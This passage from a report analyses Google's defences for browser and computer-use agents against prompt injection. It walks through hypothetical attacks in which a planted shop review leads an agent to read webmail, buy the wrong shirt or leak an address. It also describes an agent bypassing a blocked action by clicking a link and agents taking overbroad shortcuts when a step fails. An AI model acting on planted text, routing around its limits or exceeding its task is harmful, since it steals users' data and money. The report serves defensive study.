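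Google relies partly on its terms of service to enforce the confirmation step, and Google Cloud tells developers that the terms do not allow them to bypass requests for human confirmation. This gives careful companies a reason to implement the step properly, but it doesn't protect users if a developer makes a mistake.

### The seven policy categories

Google lists seven categories that help the service decide whether an action needs the user's confirmation:

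| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Financial transactions | Payments, retail checkouts and regulated goods |
| Sensitive data modification | Unauthorised changes to health, financial or government records |
| Communication tool | Sending emails, chat messages or drafts without the user |
| Account creation | Registering new accounts on websites |
| Data modification | Changes to files, data sharing and deletion of stored data |
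| User consent management | Cookie banners and privacy prompts, which the user has to handle |
| Legal terms and agreements | Accepting terms of service or binding contracts |

Google does not explain exactly when an action in one of these categories is blocked and when it requires confirmation. Financial transactions can lead to either.

Developers can turn off some of the categories by listing them in the request's `disabled_safety_policies` setting. In Google's example, the user asks a desktop agent to archive old logs, and the developer disables the data modification category so that the agent can do this without asking about each file. Disabling the category also turns off its checks on sharing and deleting data. If one of the files contained planted instructions, the agent could share or delete other files with one fewer safeguard to stop it.

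Disabling a category doesn't guarantee that its confirmations stop. In June 2026, Google added a note to its documentation warning developers of this and telling them that their programs must still handle safety decisions, according to Tech Dev Notes' change log, *Gemini Docs* (2026). One likely reason is that the categories overlap. Deleting a medical file changes both stored data and a health record, so the second category can still apply after a developer disables the first. The service can also ask for confirmation for reasons outside the seven categories, as the CAPTCHA example shows.

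Developers can also remove whole types of action, such as dragging or opening a web address directly, with a setting called `excluded_predefined_functions`. Google used this setting when it tested the 2.5 model. Its *computer use eval additional info* says the company excluded the search and navigation actions to comply with a benchmark's rules and removed references to them from the model's instructions.

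An excluded action is a firmer limit than a safety decision because the developer's program can omit the code for carrying it out. But excluding an action doesn't block other actions with the same effect. An agent that can't open an address directly can still click a link to the same page, which is how the agent in ceLLMate's early tests got around its restriction. Excluding clicks would prevent this, but it would also prevent nearly everything else the agent does on a shop's website. Google gives an example of a mobile agent without clicks, which instead has a custom function for handing control back to the user.

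### How the checks have changed since the 2025 model card

Google DeepMind's October 2025 model card described the first version of this system in broader terms. A safety monitor would prevent high-risk actions that Google's policies prohibit, require confirmation before high-stakes actions, and block access to sites known to have illegal or dangerous content. The launch post gave bypassing CAPTCHAs, harming a system's integrity and controlling medical devices as examples of potentially high-risk or harmful actions.

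The card listed four kinds of action that needed confirmation: completing transactions, accessing sensitive information such as health or financial records, sending communications, and changing or managing files. The present categories add account creation, consent prompts and legal agreements, but the category for sensitive records now covers only changing them, not accessing them. An attacker who wants to steal the user's medical history needs the agent to read it, not change it. The service may still require confirmation for reading such records, because it can also ask on grounds outside the seven categories, but Google no longer lists this action.

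The card also did not mention any way to turn a category off. According to the card, the terms prohibited developers from bypassing human confirmation "where it is required". Google now lets developers influence where confirmation is required. A developer who disables the financial category and receives no confirmation request has not bypassed anything, but the developer still has to ask the user to confirm if a request arrives anyway.

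Google's documentation also now puts less emphasis on blocking dangerous sites. The current guide recommends that developers keep their own lists of allowed and blocked websites. It does not list blocking by Google among the tool's safety features, though Google may still block such sites.

### Which models support the tool

In late October 2026, Google listed four models that work with the tool: Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash (which it recommended), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Google offers the configurable safety categories on Gemini 3.x and Gemini 4 models.

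Google made the tool generally available on 30 October, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google has since scheduled requests for Gemini 4 Argon to go to its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, from 15 December. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash since 8 October, as Google announced. An agent's model can therefore change without any change to the developer's code, and the agent's resistance to planted instructions may change as well.

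Google has phased out the specialised 2.5 preview model without a clear end date. In May 2026 it was still one of two models that supported the tool. By 26 June, a copy of the guide saved in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/computer-use.txt* (2026) labelled it "Legacy", but Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave no shutdown date for it that month. In September, Google limited its 2.5 models, probably including this one, to existing users. By late October, it had dropped the model from the list of supported models.

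### What developers have to add

The sandbox that Google recommends can be a virtual machine, a container or a browser profile with limited permissions. Besides protecting the developer's computer, it can limit which accounts an attacker can reach. For example, if the browser profile is logged in only to the shop, the off-task attack can't read the user's email.

Developers can limit the agent further with site lists. Google considers a list of blocked sites a good starting point and a list of allowed sites more secure. A developer whose agent uses one shop can allow only that shop's origin, which avoids the judgement that Chrome's gating function makes for each task. This works less well for a general assistant, because the developer cannot know which sites its users will need.

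The list has to apply to every page the browser opens, including those it reaches through links and redirects. Google's sample program reads the current address after each action, but checking it only then would be too late to stop the browser from sending data that an attacker has hidden in the address. A developer can prevent this by blocking the request in the browser or on the network before it leaves the machine.

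Google also advises developers to log the prompts, screenshots, proposed actions, safety decisions and the actions the program carried out. These logs can show where an attack succeeded, though they do not stop one in progress. For instance, if a click follows a confirmation request within a few milliseconds, no person answered the request.

Google also provides a long sample instruction that developers can give the model so that it asks for confirmation in more cases. It tells the agent to fill in forms and write messages but to stop before the final step, such as pressing "Send" or "Confirm Purchase". It covers actions beyond the seven categories, including logging in to accounts, moving the user's data between systems and posting on forums. An attack that takes over the planner may also disable this instruction. The per-step service should be harder to disable this way because it is separate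 from the planner.

### Risky actions and unwanted actions

The per-step safety service and Chrome's critic both examine a proposed action before it happens, which makes them easy to confuse. Google's categories sort actions by kind, so the service's main question is whether this kind of action is risky. The critic's question is whether this user wanted this particular action. The four combinations in the shopping task show the difference:

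| | Wanted by the user | Not wanted by the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind of action that Google lists as risky** | Paying for the cheapest blue shirt | Paying for the attacker's shirt |
| **Kind of action that Google does not list** | Sorting the shirts by price | Opening the user's webmail |

A working critic would approve both actions in the first column and reject both in the second. The per-step service would require confirmation for the two payments and allow the other two actions. It would therefore interrupt a legitimate purchase and let the agent open an inbox unrelated to the task.

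A Google Cloud example shows the same gap. A user asks the agent to buy a Pixel phone, and the agent finds a scam that promises a free phone for completing a survey. Google concedes that the model may complete the survey. The user didn't ask for this, but filling in a survey isn't one of the seven listed kinds of action.

A check on the kind of action can work without recognising malicious text, and it also applies when the agent makes a mistake of its own, such as misreading a page and pressing the wrong button. It is easier to recognise a payment than to decide whether the payment is for the right shirt. The service leaves that second decision to the user, so the check's value depends on how well people judge such requests.

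Like Chrome's critic, the service needs some context to determine what a click will do. It could use the screenshot, which may contain the attacker's text, or the model's statement of intent, which could be misleading if the planner has been hijacked. Google does not say which of these the service uses, whether it also uses the user's request, or how often it misclassifies actions.

### The three attacks, and a disabled category

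In the off-task attack, the service will probably allow the first steps, because opening webmail and reading a message fall into none of the seven categories. It should require confirmation if the agent tries to email the data to the attacker. If the agent enters the data into a form on another site, the data modification category might apply, since it covers data sharing. Data hidden in a web address would be harder to catch, because the action looks like ordinary navigation. A short list of permitted sites would stop the attack earlier and more reliably.

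The in-task attack ends in a payment, so the service should require confirmation even if the planted review got past the planner, the classifier and the developer. The user may then notice the wrong shirt, if the developer's program shows the basket's contents. An altered delivery address is easier to miss. None of the categories mentions addresses, so the agent may change the address without confirmation, and the later request to approve the payment need not include it.

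The same-site leak doesn't clearly fit any one category. A public review is communication, but Google's description of that category mentions only emails, chat messages and drafts. Posting the user's address in a review might count as data sharing. A developer who wants certainty can write a rule, such as one that blocks the request that submits a review on that shop's website.

If the developer finds the checkout confirmations tiresome and disables the financial category, the off-task attack and the same-site leak become no easier. But the change may remove the one safeguard in the API that was likely to interrupt the in-task attack. The user, who may not know about the setting, could then pay for the wrong shirt.

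Developers have a reason to reduce interruptions. The Next Web noted that the savings from running computer use on Google's cheaper Flash model depend partly on how often the safeguards pause the agent for confirmation. Running an agent overnight is of little use if it has to wait until morning for someone to approve a click.

A developer can disable the category more safely by replacing it with a rule in the program. The program controls the browser, so it can read the total and the delivery address from the shop's checkout page. It can then pay without asking if the total is within the user's limit and the address matches the saved one, and ask otherwise. Text in a review can't change this check, though a cheap shirt from the attacker would still pass. The developer has to write the rule for each shop and update it when the page changes, so it suits an agent that always buys from the same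 few suppliers better than one that shops anywhere.

### Policy Guardian, where Google can enforce the decision

Google's cloud agent runs on Google's own machines, so Google can enforce its decisions there. Policy Guardian checks the agent's commands, scripts and file changes before anything runs and can block them.

Google gives an example of an agent acting unsafely without an attacker's involvement. When one step of a task fails, the agent may try to solve the problem with a shortcut, such as running a command that affects far too much or changing files outside its task folder. Policy Guardian combines fixed rules with a second model for unclear or riskier cases. It blocks destructive commands and access to sensitive parts of the system. In other cases, it can return feedback so that the planner tries a safer approach, or ask the user to confirm.

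Commands are easier to check than clicks, but a harmless-looking command can start a script that deletes a folder, so Google inspects both the command and the script.

Policy Guardian's second model brings in the question that the Computer Use categories leave out, whether the operation serves the request. The cloud agent's Action Safety Agent compares actions on websites with the request in a similar way. The table sets these checks beside the two that Google provides for Chrome and for outside developers:

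| Check | What it examines | Does it compare the action with the user's request? | Who enforces the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step safety service | Actions proposed through the Computer Use API | Google does not specify | The developer's program |
| User Alignment Critic | Actions proposed by Chrome's planner | Yes | Chrome |
| Policy Guardian | Commands, scripts, file edits and outbound requests | Yes, when the operation is unclear or riskier | Google's cloud |
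| Action Safety Agent | Actions on websites and in connected apps | Yes, before an action that changes something | Google's cloud |

Policy Guardian would do little against the in-task attack or the same-site leak, because both need only clicks and typing on the shop's website. It could help against the off-task attack if the planted review leads the agent to send the stolen data with a command or script instead of a web form.

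Before launch, Google's security teams planted hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages to see whether the cloud agent would leak data, get around confirmation prompts or misuse its sandbox. Google says the tests exposed gaps, and that it used the findings to strengthen the defences and build automated tests. It has not published success rates for the attacks before or after the changes.

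## User confirmation and takeover, from Project Mariner to Chrome

When Policy Guardian or the per-step safety service can't determine whether an action should go ahead, it can ask the user to decide. Chrome's agent also asks the user before making purchases or sending messages. These requests protect users only if they notice that something is wrong, and Google has relied on them to do so since Project Mariner, its first browser agent.

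### Project Mariner and the watching user

In December 2024, Mariner could act only in the active tab, and its safety depended largely on the user watching it work there. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that it asked for final confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as purchases. They also said Google was working to make the model prioritize the user's instructions over those planted by third parties, but they gave no results.

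The active-tab rule kept the agent where the user could see it, though it did not limit which sites the agent could use. According to People Matters, Kavukcuoglu said Google wanted users to know exactly what the AI was doing for them. The rule also meant that users had to watch the agent in real time and could not use the computer for anything else. The agent also avoided accepting cookies or agreeing to terms of service.

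Google dropped this arrangement in May 2025. According to ITdaily's *Google Rolls out Project Mariner* (2025), the move to virtual machines let people keep working while the agent ran, but nobody can closely follow ten tasks at once. Users had a live view, a written list of steps and a replay. Tasks that needed an answer from the user appeared under "Needs attention".

The new version asked for confirmation before steps such as accepting terms of service or finalising a payment. If the user took over to enter a password or payment details and later shared a recording of the task, the recording showed a blank screen for the part the user had controlled.

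Google also let users approve a method in advance. With "teach and repeat", which Google (2025) announced at its developer conference, the user recorded a task while explaining it aloud. Mariner turned the recording into a list of steps that the user could edit before running it.

Google warned that the safety features might not always work as expected and that Mariner might not always ask for confirmation when it should. It told users to supervise important tasks closely and said the features were no substitute for "your active oversight". Google was therefore asking for the same attention as before, even though it had moved the browser off the user's screen.

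Google shut Mariner down in May 2026, after launching Chrome's agent. Like Mariner, Chrome's agent asks the user for confirmation, lets them take over and shows a list of its steps.

### When Chrome stops to ask

Parker describes three situations in which Chrome asks the user before the agent continues. A different mechanism enforces each one, and the mechanisms are not equally reliable.

| When Chrome asks | What enforces the request | What can get past it |
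|---|---|---|
| Before the agent opens a sensitive site, such as a bank or a medical service | A fixed list of sites | Any site missing from the list |
| Before Chrome signs in to a site through Google Password Manager | The password manager, whose stored passwords the model cannot read | Any account the user is already logged in to |
| Before a purchase, a message or another consequential action | Mainly a model's judgement | Any action the model does not recognise as consequential |

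The list of sensitive sites is the strongest of the three because it is a deterministic check. A planted review cannot change whether Chrome treats a bank's site as sensitive. But Parker does not publish the list, and his examples do not include webmail. If webmail is missing, the agent can open the user's inbox without triggering this check.

Google Password Manager fills in the login itself, so an attacker cannot trick the model into revealing a password it has never received. But once Chrome has signed in, a hijacked agent can use the account as the user could. Chrome's settings list the sites where the user has let Gemini sign in automatically, which suggests that one approval can cover later tasks. The user can remove a site from the list at any time.

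The third trigger matters most for shopping. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or have the user complete the next step. At launch, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy button themselves, and the post button for social media. However, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists completing a purchase without the user's permission as a possible mistake, so the pause is not guaranteed. If the model fails to ask, an attack could succeed without the user's approval.

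Chrome may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before other consequential actions, namely sending communications, changing the user's data, submitting web forms, scheduling events and opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data.

By July 2026, Google had added a confirmation at the start of each task. According to Google's April instructions, the agent began work as soon as the user submitted a request. In the July instructions, the user first reviews a plan, checks that Gemini has understood the request and the personal information involved, and clicks "Start Task".

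This is a good time to ask, because the agent has usually not yet read the pages it will visit. A review on the shop's site cannot have influenced the plan, although a page the user already has open might have. But Google does not say that Chrome holds the agent to the approved plan. In ceLLMate, the rules that the user confirms at the start bind the agent for the rest of the task.

While the agent works, Chrome lists each step in a work log. The user can pause or stop the agent, or take over the task and later give it back. Closing the task's tab also stops the agent. If the agent needs something while the user is elsewhere in Chrome, a notification appears at the top of the browser.

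Gemini's cloud agent asks for confirmation in fewer situations. Google argues that human oversight works in practice only if the agent does not interrupt people during routine research. The agent hands the browser to the user at sign-in and account sign-up pages, and the Action Safety Agent can still require confirmation after the user chooses "Always allow". On the web and on Android in the United States, Google Password Manager can also fill in saved logins on sites the user approves, again without showing the password to Google's models.

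### Confirmation, takeover and supervision

Google asks users to do three things, each of which can fail in its own way. In a confirmation, the agent proposes a step and carries it out once the user approves. In a takeover, the user performs the step. In supervision, the user watches the agent and intervenes without being asked. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes checkpoints before irreversible or ambiguous steps from controls that let a person interrupt at any time.

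Confirmation and agent-requested takeovers both depend on the system recognising that a step matters. A user supervising the agent can catch an action that every automatic check has missed, but only by paying attention, often for several minutes in which nothing goes wrong.

At checkout, takeover has an advantage over confirmation because the user who presses the buy button sees the shop's own page, including any details it gives of the basket, total and address. A confirmation may show only a short description of the step. Google does not say how Chrome produces that description. If the planner writes it, a hijacked planner could mislead the user, as it might with the explanations that the Computer Use API returns.

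Takeover does not undo what the agent did earlier. If an attacker has already made the agent put the wrong shirt in the basket, giving the user the last click helps only if the user checks the basket before buying.

Users also get conflicting advice about supervision. TechSpot told readers they did not need to monitor auto browse because Chrome would alert them when it needed permission, and 9to5Google noted that they could visit other sites while it worked. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and holds users responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. Most people will probably assume they don't have to watch an agent that works in the background.

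### What a request lets the user see

In the off-task attack, a confirmation request would probably look wrong to anyone who read it, since a user who is buying a shirt has no reason to approve an email to a stranger. But if webmail is not on the sensitive list, the agent may read the inbox without asking, and Chrome would first ask when the agent tries to send the message or submit a form.

The same-site leak should also stand out to the user, who never asked for a review. Google lists submitting web forms among the actions that need confirmation, so Chrome should ask before the agent posts the review. But the request has to show that the form is a public review containing the user's address, because a request to "submit the form" would look like a normal part of shopping.

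The in-task attack is the hardest to notice, because the user already expects to be asked to approve a shirt purchase. Techlicious reports that auto browse presents the cart for review. A blue shirt at $18 matches the user's request, and the user can't tell from the cart that another blue shirt cost $14. A changed delivery address is easier to catch if the checkout page displays it and the user reads that far.

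An experiment with a different browser agent suggests how people behave at this point. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people worked through 16 tasks on websites that each contained one manipulative design, such as a misleading question or a pre-ticked box. They did half the tasks themselves, and for the other half they watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator and could pause or abandon a task.

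Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. Compared with people working alone, supervisors avoided the trap more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Some of this improvement came from Operator itself, which had avoided many of the traps without help in an earlier test. In the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask the user in that test, 25% to 82% of supervisors avoided the trap, depending on the task.

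The supervisors also looked mainly at what the agent had chosen, and several admitted that they had ignored the alternatives. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and later realised that they might be too small.

The in-task attack exploits this habit. People may carefully check the shirt in the basket without looking for a cheaper one. The experiment had only about 11 people per task in each condition, and it tested manipulative designs, not planted instructions. Participants watched recordings and were not spending their own money.

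### How often people approve

Researchers had studied this problem long before browser agents. Reviewing that work, Yan (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026) notes that people may overlook or misunderstand the permissions software requests, and that repeated privacy notices add up to a substantial burden. Michael and Roesner (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026) add that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

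Agents make this worse by asking more often. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, but none from Google, and found that most relied on frequent approval requests or on automatic reviewers that gave users little insight or control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

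The largest test comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Claude Code's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

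Anthropic published these figures to justify making the checker its default, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. A command is also harder to read than a shopping basket. Still, approval fatigue would produce the decline seen during a session, and low stakes alone are unlikely to explain it, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Real users show signs of the same fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to failures in user review. In 80 of them, the actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had turned off the prompts, and in 31 the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

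In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or time pressure rather than growing trust in the agent, and a company could be wrong to treat a long record of approvals as a sign that users want fewer checks.

In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware of their own lapses in oversight. Google's advice to be "extra watchful" during sensitive tasks relies on people noticing when their attention slips.

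The 113 participants in Yan's experiment were closer to Chrome's users, because none of them worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions in a day of emails and travel. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on the ten that a model had passed to them, and a third set rules in advance for four kinds of action.

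| Test | Requests before or during the session | Share of excessive or dangerous actions refused when people were asked |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, every action | 18 | 60% |
| Yan, a model handles the routine actions | 10 | 54% |
| Yan, rules set in advance | 10.9 on average | 33% |
| Anthropic, early in a session | Few | About 17% |
| Anthropic, after many requests | 50 or more | About 5% |

Setting rules in advance did not help much, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and so postponed the decision. The 33% excludes actions that this group's "never" rules blocked without a request. Counting those, the group blocked 40% of the excessive actions, still less than either of the other groups.

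Participants' choices varied with how well an action seemed to fit the day's plans. When they decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. About 35% approved an extra $12 for travel insurance or let the assistant read private messages, and 21% approved a public post about their travels.

These differences suggest that people would refuse a same-site leak more often than an in-task attack, because a public post looks more out of place than a purchase. The comparison is loose because no attacker made Yan's assistant exceed its task. Some participants may also have wanted insurance, in which case approving it was not a mistake. An attacker's higher-priced shirt offers the user no such benefit, but the user may not know that.

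### Asking rarely, at steps that are hard to undo

One could object that these results come mostly from systems that ask too often, whereas Chrome does not ask before every click. If it asks only when the agent is about to pay or send something, users should have less chance to form a habit of approving requests without reading them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends matching oversight to impact, with logs and later checks for low-risk navigation and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions.

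The decline in Anthropic's test supports this reply, as does its finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan that poses no danger, often because they want a different approach, but rejecting it does mean they have read it. They may read Chrome's new review at the start of a task with similar attention.

Keeping confirmation requests rare does not seem to be enough on its own, however. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, cutting the requests from 18 to ten did not make people refuse more of the excessive actions. But ten requests in about 11 minutes is still frequent, and neither study tested the case that matters most for Chrome, a single request before a payment with the user's own money.

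It is also unclear how rare Chrome's requests are. Google's list includes web forms, and a checkout can contain several. If each task produced three requests, an illustrative number, an AI Pro subscriber who used the full allowance of 20 tasks a day would answer 60 requests, and an AI Ultra subscriber who used all 200 would answer 600. In an October 2026 review of auto browse, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, Kanchwala (2026) warned that a habit of tapping "yes" defeats the pause. Few people will use their full allowance, but the heaviest users are the most likely to develop this habit.

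To ask for confirmation only at irreversible steps, Chrome must also recognise them. Payment is an obvious case, but the agent can also leak data irreversibly by opening a link or submitting an ordinary-looking form. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter design that, like SPIDES, uses fixed rules to decide when to ask, so an attacker cannot manipulate the model into skipping the request. Chrome's check against its list of sensitive sites is similarly rule-based, but its pause before a purchase is not.

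Making confirmation requests rare leaves a problem that better requests could address. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that companies show in each request whether the user can reverse the action. For a purchase, the request could also show the item, total and delivery address next to the user's original instruction, and mark the saved address if the agent has changed it. To catch the attacker's $18 shirt, the user would also need to see the prices of the other blue shirts the agent found. The browser would have to read those from the shop's own listings, because a planner misled by the review might leave out the $14 shirt.

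## Layered safeguards compared with model-only hardening

Any of Google's safeguards can fail. For example, a user may approve a confirmation request without reading it. Google therefore combines them, and says it builds each layer of its cloud agent on the assumption that another could miss something. Model-only hardening relies entirely on one model to resist prompt injection. This makes the agent simpler to build and adds no checks that could slow it down or block a legitimate step.

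### Four premises and their objections

The argument for layers rests on four premises:

1. **Some text can steer any model that reads untrusted content.** Nobody can test every page, and adaptive attacks beat most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tried. But success rates are falling quickly, and working attacks may eventually cost more to find than they earn.
2. **A check that doesn't read the untrusted text is harder to steer.** An attacker can reach it only through whatever the planner passes on. The planner has read the text, though, and a check that sees less may approve a click it doesn't understand.
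3. **Most harm needs an action or a data flow that a check can see.** Theft usually ends in a payment, a message, a submitted form or a request to a server. Seeing an action is not the same as recognising it as harmful, however, and paying for the attacker's shirt looks much like paying for the right one.
4. **The added friction is acceptable.** Most people would wait a little longer to keep their email private. But people who get too many interruptions approve requests unread or switch them off, so one annoying layer can weaken another.

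Companies that sell browser agents largely accept that some attacks will get through. OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved" for its Atlas browser, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. The disagreement is about how much a rare failure matters, which depends on what the agent can access when it happens. The premise about visible actions is weakest for a shopping agent, because the in-task attack needs only actions that the user asked for.

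### Six safeguards against three attacks

In the table, "stops" means a fixed rule blocks the attack once the stated condition holds. "May stop" means the outcome depends on a model's or a person's judgement.

| Safeguard | Off-task attack | In-task attack | Same-site leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened model | May stop | May stop if the review contains a command | May stop |
| Page classifier | May stop | May stop if the review contains a command | May stop |
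| User Alignment Critic | May stop | May stop if the colour, price or address looks wrong | May stop |
| Agent Origin Sets | Stops if the webmail is not on the lists | Does not address | Does not address |
| Per-step safety service | May stop | May stop by requiring confirmation of the payment | May stop |
| Confirmation or takeover | May stop | May stop if the user notices the wrong shirt or address | May stop |

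Google doesn't describe any product with all six safeguards. Chrome has five, all except the Computer Use API's per-step service. The API has a hardened model, an optional screenshot scan and the per-step service, and it relies on the developer's program to ask for confirmation. An API agent therefore has no safeguard that firmly stops the off-task attack unless its developer adds a list of allowed sites.

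Safeguards marked "may stop" can fail for the same reason, so five such entries in a column don't amount to five separate chances of stopping an attack. If the review falsely claims that the attacker's $18 shirt is the cheapest, the model, the classifier and the critic may all miss the attack because none of them knows the claim is false. The user who approves the payment probably doesn't know either.

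### When layers multiply

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one technique gets past all three, the share can be as high as 10%, in which case the two extra layers add no protection.

The share of attacks that beat all three layers is the share that beat the first, times the share of those that also beat the second, times the share of those that also beat the third. Testing each layer separately gives only the first of these numbers. The other two can be much higher than 10%, because the attacks that reach the later layers are not a random sample.

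Even a small overlap in the attacks that different layers miss matters. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks when tested separately, and 1% of attacks use a trick that beats all three. If the remaining failures are independent, about 1.1% of attacks get through, roughly ten times the 0.1% expected under full independence. An attacker who can experiment will look for the tricks that beat every layer and use only those.

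An injection that gives a plausible excuse might get past several safeguards at once. For example, a message saying that a shop needs the user to confirm a code from their email could lead the planner to open the inbox, look like an ordinary shop notice to the classifier, and give the critic or the user a reason to approve the action.

Layers are less likely to share failures when they use different information. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure shared by two models in Agent-E, an open-source agent. One model sometimes summarised a malicious instruction from a page as a step in a plan, and the other then carried out the step as if it came from a trusted source. The second model added little protection because it relied on the first model's summary. When the researchers also gave the planning model the user's original request, the share of remaining attacks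 that Agent-E stopped at the planning stage rose from 19.35% to 43.59%. Chrome's critic also checks against the user's goal, so this result supports that part of its design.

False alarms also accumulate across layers. If three layers each wrongly interrupt 2% of ordinary tasks, and their mistakes are independent, about 5.9% of tasks are interrupted at least once. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 2%. Independence between layers therefore improves safety but also increases unnecessary interruptions.

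### What companies have measured

Google tests its layers together, which is the right way to find weaknesses they share. Parker writes that security researchers create a varied set of attacks for Chrome, and language models then expand it. An automated system uses the expanded set to build malicious websites in a sandbox and tries to derail the agent. Google measures the attack success rate after engineering changes, so it can tell when a change has weakened a defence. It prioritises attacks that could do lasting harm, such as those that make payments or steal login details.

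Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of the Chrome agent's security boundaries, and it accepts reports about its cloud agent through a separate AI reward programme. These programmes can uncover individual flaws but don't measure how often attacks succeed.

Google evidently has attack success rates for Chrome, but Parker's post doesn't give any. Neither do the 2025 Computer Use model card or Google's post on the cloud agent, though that post describes pre-launch tests. Such omissions are common in the industry. Staufer, Feng and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 widely used products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026).

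OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from the outcomes of its attempts. OpenAI aims to find and patch working attacks before criminals use them, much as Google does in its testing. Perplexity has published scores for its injection detector, but these measure only that layer, not how often attacks succeed against its Comet browser as a whole.

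Anthropic provides the most useful comparison because it runs the same tests with and without added safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers three settings:

- **Browser use:** professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The added safeguards were auto mode, which combines a scan of incoming content with a checker that blocks dangerous actions.
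- **Coding:** Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The only added safeguard was the scan.
- **Computer use:** the same tool made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, again with only the scan added.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, without and then with the added safeguards. All the models reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | Browser use, with auto mode added | Coding, with a scan added | Computer use, with a scan added |
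|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% |

The browser results are strong evidence for layered safeguards. About 406 of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. Attack success rates across the four models ranged from 0.93% to 31.5% without safeguards, but were all 0.08% or less with auto mode. This matters for Google because it sometimes moves developers' requests from one Gemini model to another, and good layers leave an agent less exposed when the new model resists attacks less well.

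Hardening the model also produced large gains. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the success rate of browser attacks from 31.5% to 3.70%, and in coding and computer use, Opus 5 without safeguards did better than Opus 4.8 with them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model, released in October, mostly matched the larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it operated a computer through its graphical interface.

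The scan alone helped much less than auto mode did. In computer use, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in seven of the 14 scenarios without the scan and in eight with it. Safeguards also had limited effect on an earlier model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that by the 200th attempt, attackers had broken 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Checking actions as well as incoming content may explain the better browser results, but the tests also used different attackers and scenarios.

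Anthropic states that the scan and the action checker fail independently. The published browser results can't confirm this because they cover only the two together. Two independent layers that each missed 5% of the attacks that beat Opus 4.8 would let through about one in 400, which matches the result, but the result would be the same if one layer missed one in 400 and the other stopped none.

The zero success rates also need careful interpretation, because attempts within a scenario are not independent. Zero successful attacks across 129 independent scenarios would be consistent with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. Anthropic also designed the browser test and does not say whether attackers could adapt their text to auto mode specifically.

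Adding safeguards to a model doesn't guarantee a large improvement. In an earlier test of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the extension's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

Comparable figures for Gemini are scarce. Anthropic's July card also reports a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks, in which the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The chart includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns that the Gemini result is not directly comparable because the competition that supplied the attacks had targeted that model.

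### How the surrounding software changes a model's resistance

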